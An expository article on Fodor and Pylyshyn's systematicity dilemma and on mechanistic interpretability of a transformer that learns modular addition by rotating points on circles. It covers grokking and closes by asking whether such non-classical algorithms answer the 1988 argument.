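# Non-symbolic algorithms found inside trained neural networks, and what they show about Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

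## Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma and how a trained network can test it

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. In the 1980s, several psychologists and computer scientists, notably David Rumelhart and James McClelland, proposed that the mind is a system of this kind. Their proposal, called connectionism, competed with the older idea that thinking is computation over symbols. On that older account, the mind holds structured, sentence-like expressions and transforms them according to their form.

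In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the best-known attack on connectionism. Later writers usually present its argument as a dilemma. If a network has no symbol structures inside it, it cannot explain why thought is so orderly. If it does have them, it is only another way to build a symbol system, and psychology learns nothing new from it. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) call this a common framing and allow that the two horns may really be a single objection, but they separate them because people so often confuse them.

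The dilemma leaves little room for a third possibility, a network whose internal states represent things and which follows a procedure we can write down, even though those states have no symbols as parts for the procedure to act on. Such a procedure is a non-classical algorithm. Researchers have since analyzed trained networks and found candidates. Whether these candidates qualify depends on what the 1988 paper meant by symbol structure, explanation and cognition.

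### Two conditions for a classical architecture

Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with what classicists and connectionists agreed on. Both held that minds have representational states, which encode how the world is, and both accepted that the brain, seen as tissue, is a network of cells. Nor was the dispute about explicit rules, because a classical computer can have its whole program wired in. Only its data must be explicit, as symbols on its tape or in its registers. The two camps disagreed about the structure of representations and the operations that apply to them, and the paper defines a classical architecture by two conditions.

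One is a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some representations are atomic, with no meaningful parts, and others are complex, with parts that are themselves atomic or complex representations. The meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Each of these parts is called a constituent, and it is present whenever the whole is present, as "A" is in "A&B" ("&" means "and").

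The other condition is that operations respond to structure. For example, a rule of inference may take any expression of the form P&Q and produce P. It turns "A&B" into "A" and "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" into "(A or B or C)", because it depends only on the expression's form.

Two toy machines illustrate the contrast. The classical one has a tape with expressions on it, such as "A", "B", "A&B" and "C&D", and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. In the inference from A&B to A, one expression on the tape therefore causes another. The connectionist machine is a small network of labelled nodes. When the node labelled "A&B" becomes active, activity spreads along a connection and excites the node labelled "A". Both machines get from A&B to A, but the expression on the tape that means A&B literally contains one that means A, whereas neither node in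 the network is part of the other.

The label on the node is misleading because the label has parts and the node does not. Labels don't affect what a network does. Replacing them leaves the network's changes of state the same, whereas changing the symbols on a classical machine's tape changes what the machine does.

Fodor and Pylyshyn meant the two conditions literally, as claims about brains. If the mind is classical, some physical relation joins the brain state for "A" to the brain state for "B" in "A&B", and the same relation, or one that works the same way, joins "A&B" to "C" in "(A&B)&C". These brain states and relations must also cause the behaviour. A system that held symbolic expressions but whose operations did not depend on their structure would fail the second condition, so it would not be classical. The physical locations of the symbols do not matter, so neighbours in an expression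 may be far apart in a computer's memory. A classical machine may also carry out many operations at once.

### Distributed states and constituents

Connectionists could reply that their representations do have parts, because a network usually represents a thing by a pattern of activity over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this confuses the relation between a representation and its constituents with the relation between a pattern and its units. Constituents are parts that have meanings of their own, so constituency is a relation between representations. Units are at a lower level than the pattern they carry, and a single unit may represent nothing even though the pattern represents something. A pattern over a thousand units can therefore be atomic, meaning that it has no constituents.

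Finding that a trained network spreads a number or a word over hundreds of neurons does not show whether the network has symbol structures, since a classical machine can also spread the contents of its registers over physical space.

The matter is harder when the units do mean something. Many connectionists represented an everyday concept such as CUP by a pattern over "microfeatures", units that stand for properties like having a handle. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, the handle feature is part of the definition of CUP but not a constituent of it, just as being unmarried is part of the definition of "bachelor" although the phrase "unmarried man" is not part of the word. A constituent is literally a part of the representation, as "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

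Writing grammatical roles into the features does not help much either. Suppose the thought that John loves Mary is the set of features John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. If we add the thought that Bill hates Sally, the combined features are the same as those for John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary, so the two situations have the same representation. Finer features, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, remove this ambiguity, but then the system needs about as many primitive features as the language has sentences. Features with internal structure would avoid this explosion, but they would also bring back constituents. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky later tried to avoid both problems by using products of vectors to bind fillers, such as John, to roles, such as subject.

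### Systematicity

The case for constituents rests on systematicity, the fact that a mind able to think some thoughts can also think structurally related ones. We don't find native speakers of English who know how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare such a speaker with someone who has memorised part of an enormous phrase book. That person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry can be learned without the others. People do learn vocabulary in this piecemeal way, but their knowledge of grammar is not piecemeal.

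The classical explanation is that sentences and thoughts are built from shared parts. Suppose that English allows the pattern noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a transitive verb. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and anyone who has mastered the grammar knows all four. If each sentence were an atom, knowing one would be no more reason to expect someone to know another than knowing the word "rabbit" is to expect them to know "tree". Thought is systematic too, so by the same reasoning the mental representation of John's loving the girl must have the same parts as the representation of the girl's loving John.

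An older argument for symbol structure started from productivity, the claim that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. A connectionist could reject that idealisation, since no one ever actually understands an unlimited number. The argument from systematicity needs a weaker premise, and it doesn't depend on language. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. The same goes for inference, where nobody finds minds that can conclude P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn call minds with such gaps punctate and hold that they do not occur.

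An engineer can wire a network so that it has a node for aRb (a stands in the relation R to b) only if it has one for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that nothing in connectionism requires this. A network's representations form a list, and a list can include aRb without bRa. A theorist who says that all biological networks happen to be systematic still has to explain what mechanism produces only systematic minds. The only such mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of was classical architecture.

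Systematicity in this sense requires an explanation of systematic behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with minds whose language has exactly four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb). A lookup table with four entries gives perfectly systematic behaviour and is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language. But the table doesn't explain why every one of these minds has all four sentences and never only three, whereas an analysis of the sentences into two terms and a relation does.

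In a prominent attempt to meet the challenge, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, became systematic after training on many small artificial languages. In these languages, some nonsense words name coloured discs and others name operations on the neighbouring words, such as repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas ran the best published model on 100 random test strings from Lake and Baroni's grammar. The model was right on 51 strings however words and colours were paired, and wrong on 25 under every pairing. For the other 24, the result depended on the pairing. The model could learn a word meaning "repeat n times" for n between 2 and 8, the range used in training, though its accuracy fell towards the upper end. It could not learn the same word for 9, or even for 1, where the operation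 leaves its input unchanged.

These are failures of behaviour, and a better model might not have them. The paper's other complaint is that Lake and Baroni never say what in their training method guarantees systematic behaviour or explains it when it appears. This complaint would apply even if the model scored perfectly. Answering it requires finding out how the network produces its outputs.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an objection by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who argued that classicism has the same problem explaining systematicity, because a system can have compositional representations and still not be systematic. For example, a grammar can let only "a" fill the first place of a relation and only "b" or "c" fill the others, so the system has constituents but cannot form every combination of them. Goodale and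 Mascarenhas discuss such a grammar and answer that it is more complicated than the unrestricted one and needs a special motive, so classical systems are systematic by default, if not by necessity. That answer seems fair, but if classical architecture provides systematicity only by default, a network should not have to guarantee it. Russin and colleagues report a similar point from Robert Hadley, who thought the demand for necessity too strong because a programmer can make a classical system unsystematic as well.

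### The two horns and the four routes

The first horn follows from the argument about systematicity: a network whose representations lack constituents does not explain why cognitive capacities come in related clusters. The second horn concerns networks whose representations have constituents, which Fodor and Pylyshyn do not deny are possible. One can build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of network units and give it a language with combinatorial structure. The result is a classical machine made of unusual parts, and the network is its implementation, the lower-level machinery that carries out a procedure already fully described at a higher level.

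*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) states that if networks are only a method for implementing cognition, their internal states are of no use for understanding mental representations, and psychology needs symbol systems as much as it did before. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that biochemistry and quantum mechanics also describe processes that implement thought, and that a theory of networks might constrain psychology no more than those sciences do.

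The paper's conclusion leaves connectionists four routes.

1. They can hold out for representations without structure. The arguments from productivity and systematicity then stand in their way.
2. They can accept structured representations but keep association as the only mental process. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this a retreat to the philosopher David Hume's picture of the mind. Association does not respond to structure, so it remains unclear why one thought should lead to another that makes sense in the light of it. And a theorist who already has the structure may as well let mental processes use it.
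3. They can treat networks as a theory of implementation. There is no objection of principle to this, but it means redescribing what the networks do as operations on symbols.
4. They can give up the idea that networks are a general basis for modelling cognition and keep them for some processes, most likely the drawing of statistical inferences.

Trained networks can test the first horn of the dilemma, which is the one at issue in the cases that follow. A non-classical algorithm would fall under this horn, though not quite in the form Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, in which a network without constituent structure only spreads activity along paths whose strengths reflect past correlations. A network may also compute on the geometry of its states. For example, rotating a point around a circle by a given angle involves no constituents and works for every starting point and every angle, so a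 capacity that relies on rotation need not be acquired one item at a time.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's own criterion makes it hard for a defender of the classical view to quickly dismiss a procedure of this sort as implementation. They count a level as cognitive if and only if its states encode properties of the world, so a theory of how such states are related is a theory of cognition, not of implementation. They used this criterion against connectionists who might want to present their models as mere implementation. Nearly all published models gave meanings to their nodes, so they were theories of cognition and had to account for systematicity.

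The criterion also makes a procedure found in a network a candidate for the cognitive level if the states it operates on represent numbers or words, even though neurons and weights carry it out. However, a footnote in the paper allows for hierarchies of representational levels, so such a procedure might still implement another, classical procedure at a higher level. Whether it does has to be determined case by case. The long debate over escaping the dilemma includes David Chalmers's objection that the first horn, as stated, would rule out even networks that implement classical systems.

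### What researchers can read and change in a network

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument is an inference from what minds can do to what must be in them. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) makes the general point that arguments of this type contain no observation of the representations, only an inference to the supposedly best or only explanation. If a certain kind of non-classical system fails to explain a capacity, it does not follow that the brain uses a classical one.

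Russin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might know each sentence as a separate entry, and both would perform alike on those hundred sentences. Examining their internal states would in principle tell them apart, but in practice linguists rely on further behaviour, such as whether a speaker who hears one sentence with a new name immediately understands the others that contain it. Researchers can examine a trained network's internal states directly, because they can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again.

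A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. An activation is the number or vector (a list of numbers) that a part of the network produces on a given input, so it changes with the input. Roughly, the weights determine the procedure and the activations are its intermediate results.

Many of the networks that researchers have reverse-engineered are transformers. A transformer that handles text works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The values in the embedding also come from training. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them in two steps.

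The first step, attention, moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position the network computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions open to it, using the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and are long. A good match gives the other position a large share in a weighted average of the values. In symbols:

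attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A layer usually runs several of these computations in parallel, and each is called an attention head. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the queries and keys match on, so finding out requires examining the trained network.

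The second step processes each position separately with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which in a transformer is a bank of neurons between two sets of weights. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds its contribution to the MLP's output. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible output. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so a neuron that raises the logit of "8" makes the answer 8 more likely, other things being equal.

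*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways to study what a trained network does. Reverse engineering splits the network into components and then tries to identify the function of each. Concept-based interpretability starts with a concept that the network might use and looks for components that seem to correspond to it.

The concept-based approach often uses linear probes. Researchers record a network's activations on many inputs and fit a weighted sum of them that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a number is even. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. The probe establishes only a correlation between the activations and the property. In that respect, its output is like the label on a node in the toy machine, which can be accurate without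 affecting what the machine does.

Researchers intervene on a network to find out which components produce its behaviour. In ablation, they remove a component, or replace its activation with an average over many inputs, and measure what the network can no longer do. A drop in performance shows that the behaviour depended on the component, but not what the component contributed. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may have compensated.

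Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different input, gives more specific evidence. For example, a researcher can run an addition network on 3 + 5, store one component's activation, and substitute it when the network runs on 4 + 5. If the answer changes from 9 to 8, the component carries the first number in a form that the rest of the network uses. If the answer stays at 9, a probe might still read the first number from that component, but the patch gives no evidence that the answer depends on it.

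A probe can at most find things that look like constituents. The second condition in the definition of a classical architecture is about causes, so evidence about it has to come from interventions or from the weights.

### Four questions for each case

The definitions of 1988 and these methods together give four questions to ask about any procedure that researchers recover from a trained network.

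1. Do the recovered states represent something? If they do not, the procedure lies below the cognitive level by Fodor and Pylyshyn's own criterion, and it has no bearing on the first horn.
2. Do the states have constituents? It is not enough that they are spread over many neurons, or that a probe can read several properties from them. The parts must have meanings of their own and must be present whenever the whole is.
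3. Do the operations act on those constituents? If they do, the network is classical at that level and the second horn applies. A network that held structured representations and never used their structure would not be classical.
4. Do interventions show that behaviour depends on the recovered states, and on the constituents if there are any? A procedure can fit the recorded activations closely while the network gets its answers in some other way.

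## Modular addition computed by rotation

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock face. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. The number at which counting starts again, here 12, is the modulus. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and concluded from its weights and activations that it gets its answers by rotating points around circles.

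Each problem consisted of three tokens: a number a, a number b and an equals sign. With 113 choices for each number, there were 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It produced 113 logits at the equals sign, one for each possible answer.

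Each number is a single token with no digits, so nothing in the tokens for 12 and 13 marks them as neighbours. This design goes back to *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained small transformers on tables of many operations. It compared the task to filling in a Sudoku, because a network can learn about a token only from the results it gives with other tokens. In plots of the learned output weights for modular addition, the numbers sometimes formed a circle, but the plots did not show what the network did with it.

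### The algorithm

A circle with 113 equally spaced marks can represent the numbers 0 to 112. The number a lies a steps from the starting mark, and to add b we move on by b steps. After 113 steps we are back at the start, so we don't need to take a remainder separately. If w is the angle of one step, the point for a has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa).

The steps can also be longer than one mark. At frequency k each step covers k marks, so w = 2πk/113 (in radians), and the point goes round the circle k times as the number runs through its range. Frequencies k and 113 − k give mirror images, which leaves 56 different frequencies. The algorithm uses a few of these frequencies and has four steps.

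1. Encode a and b, at each chosen frequency, as the points (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and (cos(wb), sin(wb)).
2. Combine the two points into the point for the sum, using the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Score every candidate answer c by comparing its point with the point for the sum:

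   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is 1 when they coincide and smaller otherwise.
4. Add up each c's scores over all the chosen frequencies. The answer is the c with the highest total.

Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm because it represents numbers as waves and multiplies the waves together. Fourier analysis is the mathematics of splitting functions into waves.

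### Adding 5 and 4 modulo 7

A modulus of 7 is small enough to do by hand. The answer should be 2, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1 a step is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. The point for 5 is then at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975), and the point for 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434). The identities give

cos(w(5+4)) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.223

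sin(w(5+4)) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.975

The point (−0.223, 0.975) is at 102.9 degrees, two steps from the start, so it is the point for 2, which we found without computing 9 or subtracting 7.

The table gives each candidate's score at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the only distinct frequencies for this modulus.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
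| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, 2 already scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 come fairly close with 0.62. The other frequencies each have different runners-up. When the scores are added, the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and cancel elsewhere, so 2 scores 3 and every other candidate scores −0.5.

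Modulo 113, the best wrong answers score much closer to the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules it out. An answer wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies, 0.994 and 0.961, but scores −0.65 at frequency 52. A few frequencies are therefore enough, and the network in the main experiment used five of the 56.

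### How a transformer can carry out these steps

Encoding is easy because training can store the sines and cosines of all 113 numbers in the embedding, so the network never has to calculate them. The third and fourth steps are also easy. For a given candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so scoring takes only a weighted sum, and a single matrix can compute it for all candidates and frequencies at once.

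The second step needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), which a weighted sum of the inputs cannot compute. Attention can, because it multiplies a value vector by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, each head's share of attention on a rather than b was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. This formula accounted for about 98% to 99% of the variation in the attention weights. Two heads computed products this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two mostly amplified the embedded waves.

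The neurons of the MLP supply products too, which is more surprising, since all they do to their weighted sums is replace negative values with zero. Neel Nanda's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same project, gives an example. If the sum is 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb), cutting off the negative part yields roughly

0.71 + 0.695cos(wa) + 0.695cos(wb) + 0.43cos(wa)cos(wb)

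The last term is a product that was not in the input. The outputs of many neurons with different mixtures of waves can then add up to the products in the identities, while the unwanted terms cancel.

### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence that the network uses this algorithm rather than another that could also solve the task.

The researchers first looked for periodic structure using a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. Most lists need all 56, but the learned embedding had noticeable strength at only six. Five of these, frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, also appeared in later parts of the network, and the researchers call them the key frequencies. Attention weights, neuron activations and logits all varied periodically with a and b. This evidence is only suggestive, since a network could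 hold periodic codes and use them in some way other than rotation.

The weights that turn neuron activations into logits are more specific evidence. They form a 113-by-512 matrix. If the network uses this algorithm, the matrix should have rank 10, with one cosine wave and one sine wave over the candidates for each key frequency. Approximating the matrix with these ten waves left an error of less than 0.55% of its norm. Each wave also has a matching direction in the space of neuron activations, and the activation along that direction sets how strongly the wave contributes to the logits. Under the algorithm, the network should compute cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) along these directions, and those functions accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation there. For example, the cosine direction for frequency 14 carried 44.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity requires equal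 coefficients, and these are nearly equal.

The logits also fit the rotation algorithm. A weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) at the five key frequencies, with only five adjustable weights, reproduced 95% of the variation in the roughly 1.4 million logits across all pairs and candidates.

A third kind of evidence came from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula with sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Each group of neurons with the same frequency affected the logits only through waves of that frequency. For example, the 44 neurons for frequency 14 contributed only to the cosine and sine patterns of that frequency.

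Finally, the researchers intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer, and about 4.7 when it guesses evenly among 113 answers.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
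| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output matrix reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last row is the most striking, because the idealised formula has a lower loss than the network it describes. If the 5% of variation that the formula misses were useful, discarding it would have raised the loss. The improvement has no practical importance, since the network's loss was already tiny and it answered essentially every problem correctly. The results for the ten directions are stronger evidence, because the network still works when its neuron activations contain only those directions, but does worse than guessing when they are removed.

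Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights and training pairs gave similar results. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, whereas removing all the other frequencies lowered it. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data, and found some version of the algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay, a method that keeps weights small. However, for a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosine formula explained only 64% of the variation in the logits.

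More recent experiments support the central finding. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ran the frequency test at modulus 31 and, as a control, also kept or removed random frequencies. It found that networks trained with different learning rules depended on their leading frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a network that receives its numbers as images and draws the answer also uses periodic codes, combined by the same identities. Other researchers have since revised parts of the account, and some networks combine the points on the circle differently.

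### What remains unexplained

The weakest part of the reconstruction is the multiplication inside the MLP. Nanda and colleagues showed which waves go in and which come out, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this leaves the layer itself a black box. Trying every input can confirm that the layer produces the right products, but doesn't explain why its weights produce them. Yip and colleagues explain this for a related kind of network.

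*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* lists some smaller unresolved points. The embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the neurons do not use. One group of neurons belongs to no particular frequency and is active on every input, and Nanda was not sure what it contributes. Nanda also did not know how the network stores individual answers early in training, before the algorithm takes over.

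It was also unclear why training should produce waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) observes that sines and cosines can solve the task, but that this does not mean gradual adjustment of the weights will find them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why it does in simpler networks without attention. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. All of the frequencies grow during training, but a frequency grows faster if it starts strong and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are nearly in step, and eventually one frequency dominates the neuron. This would explain why different starting weights lead to different key frequencies.

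These gaps give little reason to doubt the circles or the cosine scores, but they do mean that calling this network "fully reverse-engineered", as people often do, somewhat overstates what has been shown.

### From memorised pairs to a general procedure

The network did not start out with this algorithm. It first reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs while still failing on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% much later, after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues had discovered this delayed generalisation and named it grokking. In their most extreme example, division modulo 97, a network got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on new ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), the team discovered grokking by accident when one member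 went on vacation and forgot to stop the training.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network using two measures. The first is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, which shows how well the rotation procedure would do on its own. The second is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, which shows how well the network would do without the procedure. The two measures divide training into three phases.

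- **Memorisation** (up to about epoch 1,400, an epoch being one pass through the training data). The network fits the training pairs, and removing the key frequencies makes no difference to this.
- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Accuracy on the training pairs stays perfect and performance on new pairs stays poor, so from outside nothing seems to happen. But removing the key frequencies now does more and more damage, which means that the network increasingly gets even the training answers by rotation.
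- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The remains of memorisation disappear from the weights, and performance on new pairs suddenly improves.

The sudden improvement therefore comes after the network has learned the algorithm. Until cleanup removes them, the memorised answers interfere with the correct ones on new pairs.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks without attention, some of them trained on data with so many wrong answers that they never generalised. One set of networks had an accuracy of 0.40%, but the positions of the waves in their weights were largely correct, and idealised networks built from those positions reached 95.8%. Some of that accuracy must come from the idealisation, which replaces messy weights with clean waves, but the arrangement of the waves came from the trained networks.

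Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the loss. Storing answers one by one takes more total weight as the number of pairs grows, whereas the rotation procedure needs the same amount for any number of pairs. The effect of the amount of data fits this account. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised without delay, while those trained on 20% or less did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, these networks never generalised.

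Grokking does not always require weight decay. The network in Power and colleagues' division example grokked without it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced many failures to grok to rounding errors in the softmax that stop learning. When they prevented these errors, networks grokked without weight decay or any similar restraint. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of learning, that the delay can occur without weight decay.

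The same network first lacks a systematic ability to add and later has one, which is the important fact for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. At epoch 1,400 it can add the pairs it was trained on and hardly any others, which is close to what they call a punctate mind. At epoch 14,000 it can add nearly all pairs. Only the weights have changed between the two epochs, since the architecture and the training pairs are the same. The architecture therefore allows a systematic ability but doesn't guarantee one, and whether the network has it depends on training.

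He and colleagues report a result that separates what the architecture contributes from what training contributes. In the memorisation phase, their network gave correct answers for its training pairs in either order, so a network trained on 5 + 4 also got 4 + 5 right, but it failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order. The network first adds the vectors for the two numbers, so their order cannot affect the result, whatever the weights are. Any further generalisation has to come from training, which does not always produce it. For one more complicated formula modulo 97, Power and colleagues found no generalisation even when they trained on 95% of the data. This leaves open whether a systematic ability that depends on training in this way can satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn.

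### The classical way to do the same sum

People who add 68 and 77 modulo 113 on paper usually work with digits. They add 8 and 7 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then they add 6, 7 and the carried 1 to get 14, and write it before the 5 to get 145. Since 145 is at least 113, they subtract 113 and get 32.

Column addition meets both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions. The numeral "68" has the constituents "6" and "8", and its meaning depends on their meanings and positions. The rule for a column applies to whatever digits are in it, and the arrangement of the numeral determines which column receives the carry.

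At frequency 14, the rotation procedure puts 68 at 48/113 of a turn and 77 at 61/113. These add up to 109/113 of a turn, which is the position of 32. The network does the same at its other frequencies and sums the scores. Nothing in this process corresponds to the carried 1, the intermediate result 145 or the subtraction of 113 in the pencil-and-paper method, so the network is not implementing that method.

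The two procedures should also produce different errors. Someone who forgets to carry is off by ten, while a network that lost all its frequencies except 14 would tend to be off by 8, because frequency 14 hardly distinguishes those answers from the right one. The pencil-and-paper method works for numbers of any length, and changing the modulus means changing one number in the last step, whereas the network's modulus is built into its frequencies. The network also needs a separate learned vector for every number, so it cannot represent a number outside its original 113.

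The comparison with the classical procedure is not entirely fair, because the network was never given digits. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer on ordinary five-digit addition, with a separate token for each digit. Its loss fell in several small drops, each occurring when the network learned to produce a particular digit of the answer. The input format clearly affects how a network learns to add, and the modular network is no evidence that networks given digits would not use them.

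### The four questions applied to rotation

**Representation.** The position of a point on the circles varies with the number and determines the answer, so the states seem to represent something, though it is less clear that they represent numbers. Power and colleagues note that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are the same task for a network that receives arbitrary symbols, because renaming the entries turns one table into the other. Strictly speaking, the states represent positions in a cycle. The procedure is still above the level of mere machinery, since the states stand for the items that the task is about.

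The five points that encode a number, one for each key frequency, do not behave like constituents, though a defender of the classical view might call them the code's parts. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers share a point at any frequency, so each point identifies the whole number by itself. The points also cannot be recombined. Exchanging the digits of "68" gives another numeral, "86", but combining the frequency-14 point from one number with the frequency-35 point from another gives a state that stands for no number. The point for a sum has even less structure, since it is the same for 5 + 4 as for 6 + 3 and contains neither addend.

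The input does have constituents, since a and b are separate tokens and both are present whenever the problem is. The researchers supplied that structure, and it is very simple, with two places and no nesting. Order does not matter in addition, so the network does not need to track which number has which role, whereas a mind must track roles to distinguish John's loving Mary from Mary's loving John. The case shows that a network can combine two unstructured representations by a general rule, but it is not evidence that a network could handle sentences this way.

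The network adds two numbers by turning the point for one by the angle of the other, an operation that depends on angles, not on how symbols are arranged. It also differs from the association that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected from a network without constituents, because it gives the right answer for pairs that were not in its training data. A classical theorist could consistently treat addition modulo 113 as a single basic operation and rotation as its implementation. But that operation would then be the whole task, and symbol structure would not help explain how it is done.

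The network's answers depend almost entirely on the key frequencies. This is the best-established part of the case. The interventions removed waves or replaced them with idealised ones. A more direct test would rotate the stored point for 5 by one step at every key frequency and check that the answer goes up by one. Changing the input from 5 to 6 comes close to this test, because the number enters the network only through the embedding, and the key frequencies are the part of the embedding that the later computation uses.

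## Rival reconstructions of modular arithmetic

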